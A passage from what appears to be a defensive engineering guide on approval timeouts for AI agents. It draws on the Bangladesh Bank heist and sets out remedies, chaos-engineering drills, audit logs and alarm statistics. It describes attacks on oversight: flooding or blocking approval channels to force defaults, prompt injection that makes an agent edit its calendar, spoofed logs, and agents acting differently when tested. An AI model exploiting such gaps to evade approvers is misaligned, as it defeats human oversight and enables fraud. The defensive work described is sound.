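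| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open |
| Saturday 6 February | Weekend | Weekend | Closed |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Closed |
| Monday 8 February | Open | Open | Public holiday |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open |

After that Thursday, the next working day all three cities shared was Tuesday. Even on shared working days in winter, nine-to-five staff in Dhaka and New York are never at their desks at the same time, because the cities are 11 hours apart.

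The New York Fed sent two messages dated 4 February asking about "doubtful" payment instructions, according to Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. Nobody in Dhaka read them on Friday. The printer for SWIFT messages wasn't working, and South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million from Bangladesh* quotes a bank official who said the staff took this for a common problem.

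At about 12:30 p.m. on Saturday (1:30 a.m. in New York), staff got the SWIFT terminal running and printed the messages by hand. They found queries about 46 payment orders, according to the police complaint described by Insurance Journal (2016). NDTV's *Software, Printer Issues Delayed Discovery of Bangladesh Heist* gives the date as Monday 8 February and mentions only three messages. In both accounts, the queries went unread for more than a day.

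The Fed's queries to Bangladesh Bank resembled approval requests, except that the transfers went ahead without an answer. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) explains that transfers through the Fed's payment system are often instant and final, and says the thieves timed their orders for that reason. The Fed paid out $101 million. A Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million after noticing a spelling error, and $81 million reached RCBC, a Philippine bank. Luck prevented a much larger loss. Das and Spicer reported for Reuters that the address of an RCBC branch contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, and that the match helped stop most of the other orders.

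On Monday, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to freeze the money. Manila was on holiday for the Chinese New Year, and RCBC had been disconnected from SWIFT since early Sunday, for reasons that remain unclear. The request arrived on Tuesday at 9:11. Between 10:24 and 11:37, RCBC staff moved $58 million out of the accounts. RCBC froze the accounts at 15:31, when about $10,000 was left.

The thieves withdrew only $22.7 million on Friday, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. The other $58 million, about 70% of the loss, stayed at RCBC through the long weekend, and one person there with the power to freeze an account could have saved it.

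Better weekend cover might not have been enough. RCBC had the request for more than six hours on Tuesday before it acted, and Bangladesh Bank accuses some RCBC managers of taking part. A lawyer for the branch manager told Fortune (2016) that the manager was at most negligent and naive, and that RCBC had been slow to respond.

### Four remedies and what they cost

A company can change when the timer runs, who is available, how much the agent may do at night, or when requests go out. The table shows how each change affects a request with a two-hour time limit that the agent makes at 17:00 on Friday.

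| Remedy | Effect on the Friday request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A timer that counts only staffed time | It expires at 11:00 on Monday | Delay, and a backlog on Monday |
| An on-call rota | Somebody can answer on Friday evening | Pay and disturbed evenings |
| Lower limits out of hours | None, but the agent can do less without asking | More work held until morning |
| Submission times the agent cannot choose | It reaches the approvers at 9:00 on Monday | Delays on working days too |

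#### A timer that counts only staffed time

The system keeps a calendar of staffed hours and runs the approval timeout only during them. If staff work from 09:00 to 17:00 and the timeout is two hours, a request made at 16:00 on Friday expires at 10:00 on Monday. When the agent's default is to proceed without an answer, an attacker can no longer trigger it just by waiting for the weekend. When the default is to refuse, a genuine Friday request stays open until someone can read it.

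An agent that makes two requests an hour around the clock will have a backlog of 128 by Monday at 9:00, all due to expire at 11:00. Two approvers who each review 15 an hour will get through 60 and the other 68 will expire, so the timer will have caused a flood without any attacker. The earlier limit of 60 pending requests would make things worse, because the queue would be full by 23:00 on Saturday and the system would reject everything after that. If the invoices aren't urgent, the agent should leave them in the mailbox over the weekend and submit the requests on Monday as the approvers clear the queue.

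A timer that counts only working hours can expire too early if its calendar uses the wrong time zone. Suppose the finance manager works in New York, but the server's "nine to five" is set in UTC, the world's reference time. In winter, 9:00 UTC is 4:00 a.m. in New York. The Friday request then expires at 6:00 a.m. on Monday, three hours before the manager arrives. Printing each deadline in the approver's local time makes this mistake easy to spot.

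Leaving a holiday out of the calendar has the same effect. If Monday is a holiday but the calendar doesn't list it, the request expires at 11:00 that day in an empty office, and anyone can look up the dates of public holidays. A calendar copied from a New York office would also have counted Friday 5 February 2016 as a working day in Dhaka, where Friday is part of the weekend.

The timer is safer if it runs only when the calendar lists a shift and an approver has confirmed that they are at work, for instance with the daily tap suggested earlier for testing phones. It then pauses if the approver is out sick or if a holiday is missing from the calendar. If no approver ever taps, the request is still refused at the fixed deadline.

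The agent must not be able to edit the calendar that the timer reads. Some office agents manage their users' appointments, and if the timer uses the same calendar, an injected instruction could make the agent add a Sunday shift that nobody works.

#### An on-call rota

A person on call is off duty but has agreed to answer the phone. In their 2021 warning, the FBI and CISA recommended having IT security staff on call. This is much cheaper than staffing a desk around the clock, which takes 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week divided by 40) before allowing for leave and illness.

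Organisations have reasons besides money for cutting security staff on weekends and holidays. When Semperis asked why they did so, 62% cited work-life balance, 47% said they were closed and 29% hadn't expected an attack. If staff resent the on-call rota, some calls will probably go unanswered.

Suppose on-call cover costs $500 a weekend, and an intruder copies files worth $1,000 an hour for the 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, or $64,000 in total. If the company loses the same amount and the person on call would stop the theft within half an hour, the cover pays for itself by preventing one such theft about every two and a half years.

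An attacker who can read the on-call rota knows whose phone to flood and which week the least experienced person is on call. The rota may be easy to get, because it is often in a shared document that the agent can open. Microsoft's red team found that agents reveal such details when asked. The agent should address its requests to a role, such as "finance approver", and a separate program should look up the name.

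Someone woken at 3 a.m. may approve a request just to get back to sleep. The company can limit the damage by letting the on-call person refuse requests and block traffic, but not release payments to payees whose account details have changed. An attacker who wants such a payment then gains nothing by timing the attack.

A company with offices in several countries can send approval requests to whichever office is open, so nobody has to wake up to answer them. It should keep a separate calendar for each office and look for dates when all of them are closed, as happened in Dhaka, New York and Manila on Saturday 6 February 2016.

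#### Lower limits out of hours

An agent might be allowed to pay bills of up to $1,000 without approval during the day but only up to $100 at night, when nobody would notice a mistake until morning. This is consistent with the rule that an agent's authority may shrink when approvers don't respond but must never grow.

The limit also has to cover the total for the whole closed period. If the company allows $500 a day and the count restarts at midnight, an attacker can collect $500 on Friday evening, on Saturday, on Sunday and early on Monday, for a total of $2,000 before anybody is back. A cap of $500 from closing time to the next opening prevents this.

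When the payment limit is lower after hours, some payments that needed no approval at 15:00 need it at 20:00, so the agent asks more often when nobody can answer. Lower limits work best if the agent holds those payments until morning, when the daytime limit applies again. An attacker can also act at 16:55 on Friday, while the daytime limit applies, and have the whole weekend before anyone investigates. To reduce this risk, the company can start the lower limit a few hours before closing.

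Whoever enforces the limit must be out of the attacker's reach. The hackers controlled the terminal in Dhaka that sent the orders, so a limit enforced there could also have failed. If the New York Fed had held large orders sent outside Dhaka's working hours until Bangladesh Bank confirmed them, all 70 orders would probably have waited until at least Sunday.

#### Submission times the agent cannot choose

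The system can also collect requests and release them to the approvers only at set times, say 9:00 and 13:00 on working days. Every request then gets two full staffed hours, whatever time the attacker's email arrived. This also delays requests during the week, since one made at 9:05 waits almost four hours before anyone sees it.

Attackers can also predict fixed release times. They can then disrupt the mail server for two short periods a day instead of all week, or send a flood just before 9:00. Releasing requests at random times between 9:00 and 15:00 makes attackers guess and still gives each request its full two hours. The approval system has to timestamp the requests itself, because an agent that timestamps its own can make a new request look two hours old.

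Most companies will want an exception for urgent requests, which should follow the same rule as the reserved places in the queue.

### Work that cannot wait until Monday

Some work is too urgent to hold over a weekend. Only the on-call rota solves this, because the other remedies delay the decision or limit what happens without one.

A timer that counts only staffed hours would be a poor choice for the agent that asks to disconnect a hacked computer, because a request made at 17:00 on Friday could stay open for 66 hours. That agent needs its stopgap action and a person on call who can take over before the stopgap ends.

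The company therefore has to set the length of the stopgap and the response time together. If the first person on call has 30 minutes to answer and a backup has another 30, a one-hour block can end just as the backup answers. Where a longer block would do too much harm, as with the online shop's server, the on-call staff have to answer faster, perhaps within 15 minutes each.

Many weekend deadlines are known in advance. If a payment is due on Sunday and the approver needs four staffed hours, the agent has to ask by 13:00 on Friday. It usually has the invoice long before that, so it can ask on Wednesday and leave time for a reminder.

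An invoice that arrives on Friday evening with a changed bank account and demands payment by Sunday may be genuine, but a fraudster would write the same thing. Even if a finance manager answers the phone on Saturday, the person at the supplier who could confirm the new account is probably off until Monday, so the payment should wait.

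## Testing the default and noticing an attack under way

The time limits, quotas and calendars described so far can fail in combination even if each works alone. For example, a full queue might reject the hourly test signals, or an update might delete the holiday calendar that the timer relies on. The company can look for such faults by deliberately blocking human replies on a copy of the system where the agent's actions are harmless.

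*Chaos engineering* means testing a system by deliberately causing failures. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement last updated in 2019, describes four steps. The tester chooses a measurement that shows normal behaviour, predicts that it will stay normal, causes a failure, and tries to disprove the prediction by comparing the result with a control group where nothing failed.

For the invoice agent, normal behaviour means that no payment to a changed bank account goes out without a matching approval. If the copy has lost its connection to the bank, every drill will end without a payment and look like a success. As a control, the tester should approve one $1 payment before each drill and check that it arrives.

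Testing an approval channel on the live system would be reckless, because the drill would cut off the people who approve real payments. The 2019 statement strongly favours live experiments, because systems behave differently under real traffic, but AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running failure tests outside production at least once a month. It also recommends writing down in advance which fallback should start, how much function the system may lose and how long recovery may take, so that each test has a clear pass or fail.

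A test can also mislead if the agent behaves differently while being evaluated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that this may happen. A clean drill is therefore weaker evidence about what the agent does after a refusal, such as trying a different tool, than about the timer and the default, which ordinary code should control.

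### Three drills

The drills use the time limits and quotas suggested earlier for the invoice agent, and a spare computer for the agent that watches the network. The tester can move the copy's clock forward instead of waiting three working days, as long as every part of the copy uses the same clock.

| Drill | What the tester does | Expected result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every approver unreachable | Disconnects all approvers on both channels, then has the agents propose a $1 payment to a changed account and the disconnection of the spare computer | The system tries the second channel after 10 minutes, alerts the people who maintain it, and holds the payment for three working days before refusing it. The one-hour traffic block starts at once and ends by itself | Money moves, nobody gets an alert, the block outlasts its hour, or the log shows a refusal by a person |
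| Full queue | Sends 300 junk invoices from unknown addresses, then ten from established test suppliers and two urgent requests | The approvers receive 22 requests, with the urgent ones first, and answer them all in time. The system refuses the other 290 at once | The system pays any invoice that nobody approved, or one of the 12 genuine requests expires or finds no place |
| Longest unstaffed stretch | Sets the clock to 17:01 on the Friday before a Monday holiday and has the agent propose a payment | The timer stands still until 9:00 on Tuesday, and the request stays open until Thursday at 17:00 | Money moves, or the request expires before the approvers have had their three working days |

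The first drill has a second half. The tester reconnects the approvers and approves the expired request, which should have no effect.

In the second drill, the junk requests must pass the automatic checks on orders and duplicates. Otherwise they never fill the queue, and the drill tests only the filter. In the monthly run, a script can stand in for the approvers, answering 30 requests an hour. This tests whether the queue works, but not whether tired people would catch a false invoice.

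For the third, the tester should look up the year's public holidays in a source other than the company's calendar. A tester who relied on the same calendar as the timer would miss the same holidays.

Staff need practice too. AWS recommends quarterly *game days*, on which the operations team deliberately causes failures in a realistic environment and rehearses its procedures, alerts and response under time pressure. A useful exercise is to call the on-call person on an ordinary Saturday evening and time how long they take to answer. If they take 70 minutes, the one-hour traffic block is too short or the rota has too few people.

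Late approvals are easy to leave out of a test plan, because every component still responds while the approver is away. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* puts them in the category that testers most often miss. It recommends keeping failure tests permanently and blocking any new version that fails one, and the company can do the same with the three drills and the earlier audit checklist.

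### Records worth keeping

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| How each request ended (approved, refused by a person, default, or turned away because the queue was full), by requester and hour | Defaults that cluster on Friday evenings or around one sender |
| Time from delivery to decision | Approvals within seconds, or a steady rise as the queue grows |
| Delivery failures on each channel | A fault or a blockade |
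| Actions carried out without an answer | Anything other than a stopgap that a person approved in advance |

AWS recommends logging each request's reviewer, operation and decision, the times the notice and response were sent, and whether the request moved to someone else. A system that creates the entry only when someone decides would have no record of unanswered requests, so it should open the entry when the agent asks and close it when the request ends, however it ends.

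AWS also advises monitoring the length of the approval queue. In the earlier flood of 300 requests with a two-hour timeout, an alarm on queue length would sound two hours before the first request expired. Once the company has quotas, the same flood adds only ten requests to the queue, so the warning sign is the 290 requests the system rejected.

Logging only errors would miss forced defaults, because software that pays an invoice after a timeout is working as programmed and reports no error. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends also recording successful operations, in storage that nobody can alter. It suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Approval records belong with the compliance logs, because an attacker who forces one default a month would leave only about three traces in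 90 days.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical theft in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent at work. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system records. For payments, the best independent record is the bank's own list of transactions, which the company can check daily against its signed approvals.

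None of these records shows how well the approvers judge requests. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that Singapore's framework suggests auditing the effectiveness of human approvals. The company can audit them by planting false invoices that the payment system will never pay. If approvers reject all 60 planted invoices, the company can be about 95% confident that they approve fewer than 5% of similar invoices.

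### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to detect and address anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override its decisions, and stop it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control as examples of Annex III uses. Paying suppliers is not among them, so the rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary invoice agent, but it would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

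Article 14 doesn't mention timeouts or specify what a system should do when the overseer fails to answer. What counts as its "safe state" also depends on the action, since stopping the network agent may leave an intruder connected. The article has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Silence therefore can't authorise such an action, although the law allows exceptions to this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

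### Counting expired requests, and why one is enough for an attacker

Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 requests a week and 2% of them normally end in the default, or 0.8 a week on average. The company sets an alarm for five or more in a week. If requests expire independently, the chance of a false alarm in any week is

1 − Σ C(40, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(40−k), summed over k = 0 to 4,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 40. This comes to about 0.12%, or one false alarm in 850 weeks. An alarm that sounds once in 16 years by chance deserves attention when it does sound. Real false alarms will be more frequent, because one sick day can make a whole afternoon's requests expire together, so the company should check the threshold against its own past weeks.

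The alarm would catch a flood or a long blockade. But a fraudster with one false invoice needs only one default, and in most weeks that brings the total to one or two. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem:

| Alarm at | False alarms | Chance that one forced default sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Once in 850 weeks | 0.8% |
| 3 or more | Once in 22 weeks | 18% |
| 2 or more | Once in 5 weeks | 55% |
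| 1 or more | More than every other week | 100% |

An attacker who forced one default a week would raise the ten-week total of defaults from about eight to about 18. Chance alone would produce a total that high less than 1% of the time, so a ten-week count would probably reveal the pattern, but only after ten attacks.

The company also needs an alert for each action. If the agent is supposed to refuse unanswered requests, it should never make a payment to a changed account without an approval, and the first such payment should alert somebody immediately. If the payment system verifies approvals itself, as recommended earlier, the alert will report a payment that the system has already stopped.

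A second alert goes off whenever a high-risk request expires, even though the agent did nothing. It covers attackers who want a refusal and fraudsters who are testing the channel. If five of the 40 weekly requests concern changed accounts, one of those will expire by chance about every ten weeks. That is rare enough for someone to call the approver each time and ask what happened.

### Responding to an attack

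The first step is to suspend every default that lets the agent act without approval. For the invoice agent, this includes any weekly allowance for unreviewed payments and any veto window. A single switch should suspend them all. It should be outside the agent's reach and work when the approval channel is down. Suspension only removes authority, so someone who fakes an attack can delay payments but can't obtain one. A named person should lift the suspension, because an attacker could wait out one that ended automatically.

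Stopgaps don't depend on silence, so they should stay on unless the attack works by triggering them.

Next, someone has to reach the approvers by a route that doesn't depend on the approval channel, such as calling them from a phone list kept on paper. The caller should ask each approver which requests they received and which they remember approving. If an approver doesn't remember an approval made from their account, an attacker may have taken over the account.

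The company then reviews every action that ran without a human answer, starting with those it can still reverse. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, most of the lost money left the Manila accounts after the request to freeze it had arrived, so the company should call banks before studying the logs. The review should go back to the last successful test signal if the attacker blocked every notice, or to the first gap in the numbered notices if the attacker blocked only some. It should also cover approvals given during a flood and expired requests, which may show what the attacker wanted to prevent.

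Expired requests have to go through the system again one at a time. When the agent resubmits them, each one passes through the automatic checks, counts toward its quota and gets a new deadline. The approval app shouldn't have an "approve all" button. If 240 requests expired and one was the fraudster's, a manager who came back to the long list could use that button and approve the fraudulent request with the rest.

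Afterwards, the company should add the attack to its permanent tests, as AWS recommends for any failure found in live use.

### A one-page standard for outsiders

An insurer, customer or auditor needs evidence they can check. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and states their authority, what triggers an intervention and where the matter goes next, along with a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

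The standard below applies the same approach to unanswered requests. The results are invented, on the assumption that the company has fixed the faults found in its audit and adopted the settings suggested since then.

| Requirement | Evidence to ask for | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Silence never adds to the agent's authority | The unreachable-approver drill, run on the current version | Pass: no money moved |
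| 2. The agent can't change the timer, default, calendar or logs | The list of accounts that can edit each one | Pass |
| 3. The payment system checks each approval itself | A $1 payment attempted without an approval | Pass: it refused |
| 4. Every payment matches an answer or a standing approval | The bank's list, compared with the approval records | Pass: no unexplained payments in 90 days |
| 5. Genuine requests survive a flood | The full-queue drill | Pass: approvers read all 12 |
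| 6. No request expires before an approver could have read it | The unstaffed-stretch drill | **Fail:** the calendar lacks next year's holidays |
| 7. The two channels share no weak point | A list of what each depends on | **Fail:** both need the same company login |
| 8. Harm from delay has a limit | The stopgap, its cap and the on-call response time | Pass: a request to freeze a supplier's record pauses payments to it for a day |
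| 9. Approvers catch false requests | Results from planted invoices | **Unproven:** they refused all 12, which is too few |
| 10. A named person can suspend the defaults quickly | A timed exercise | Pass: 12 minutes |

If any of the first four requirements fails, money may leave without review, and the agent should stop paying changed accounts until the company has fixed the fault. The failures in rows 6 and 7 are less serious here. An honest supplier could miss a payment, but the agent would still refuse a false invoice if nobody answered the approval request. It would be reasonable to let the agent continue and set a date for both repairs.

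Row 9 is the most worrying. The approvers refused all 12 planted invoices, but they could still be approving one false invoice in five. At that rate, attempting a $50,000 fraud would be worth $10,000 on average to an attacker, even without blocking or flooding the channel. Planting 48 more invoices would test whether the rate is below 5%.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out having an agent make payments to new bank accounts, even with human approval. Under their advice, the agent would draft each payment and a person would start it, so if the approver did not respond, the payment would remain a draft.
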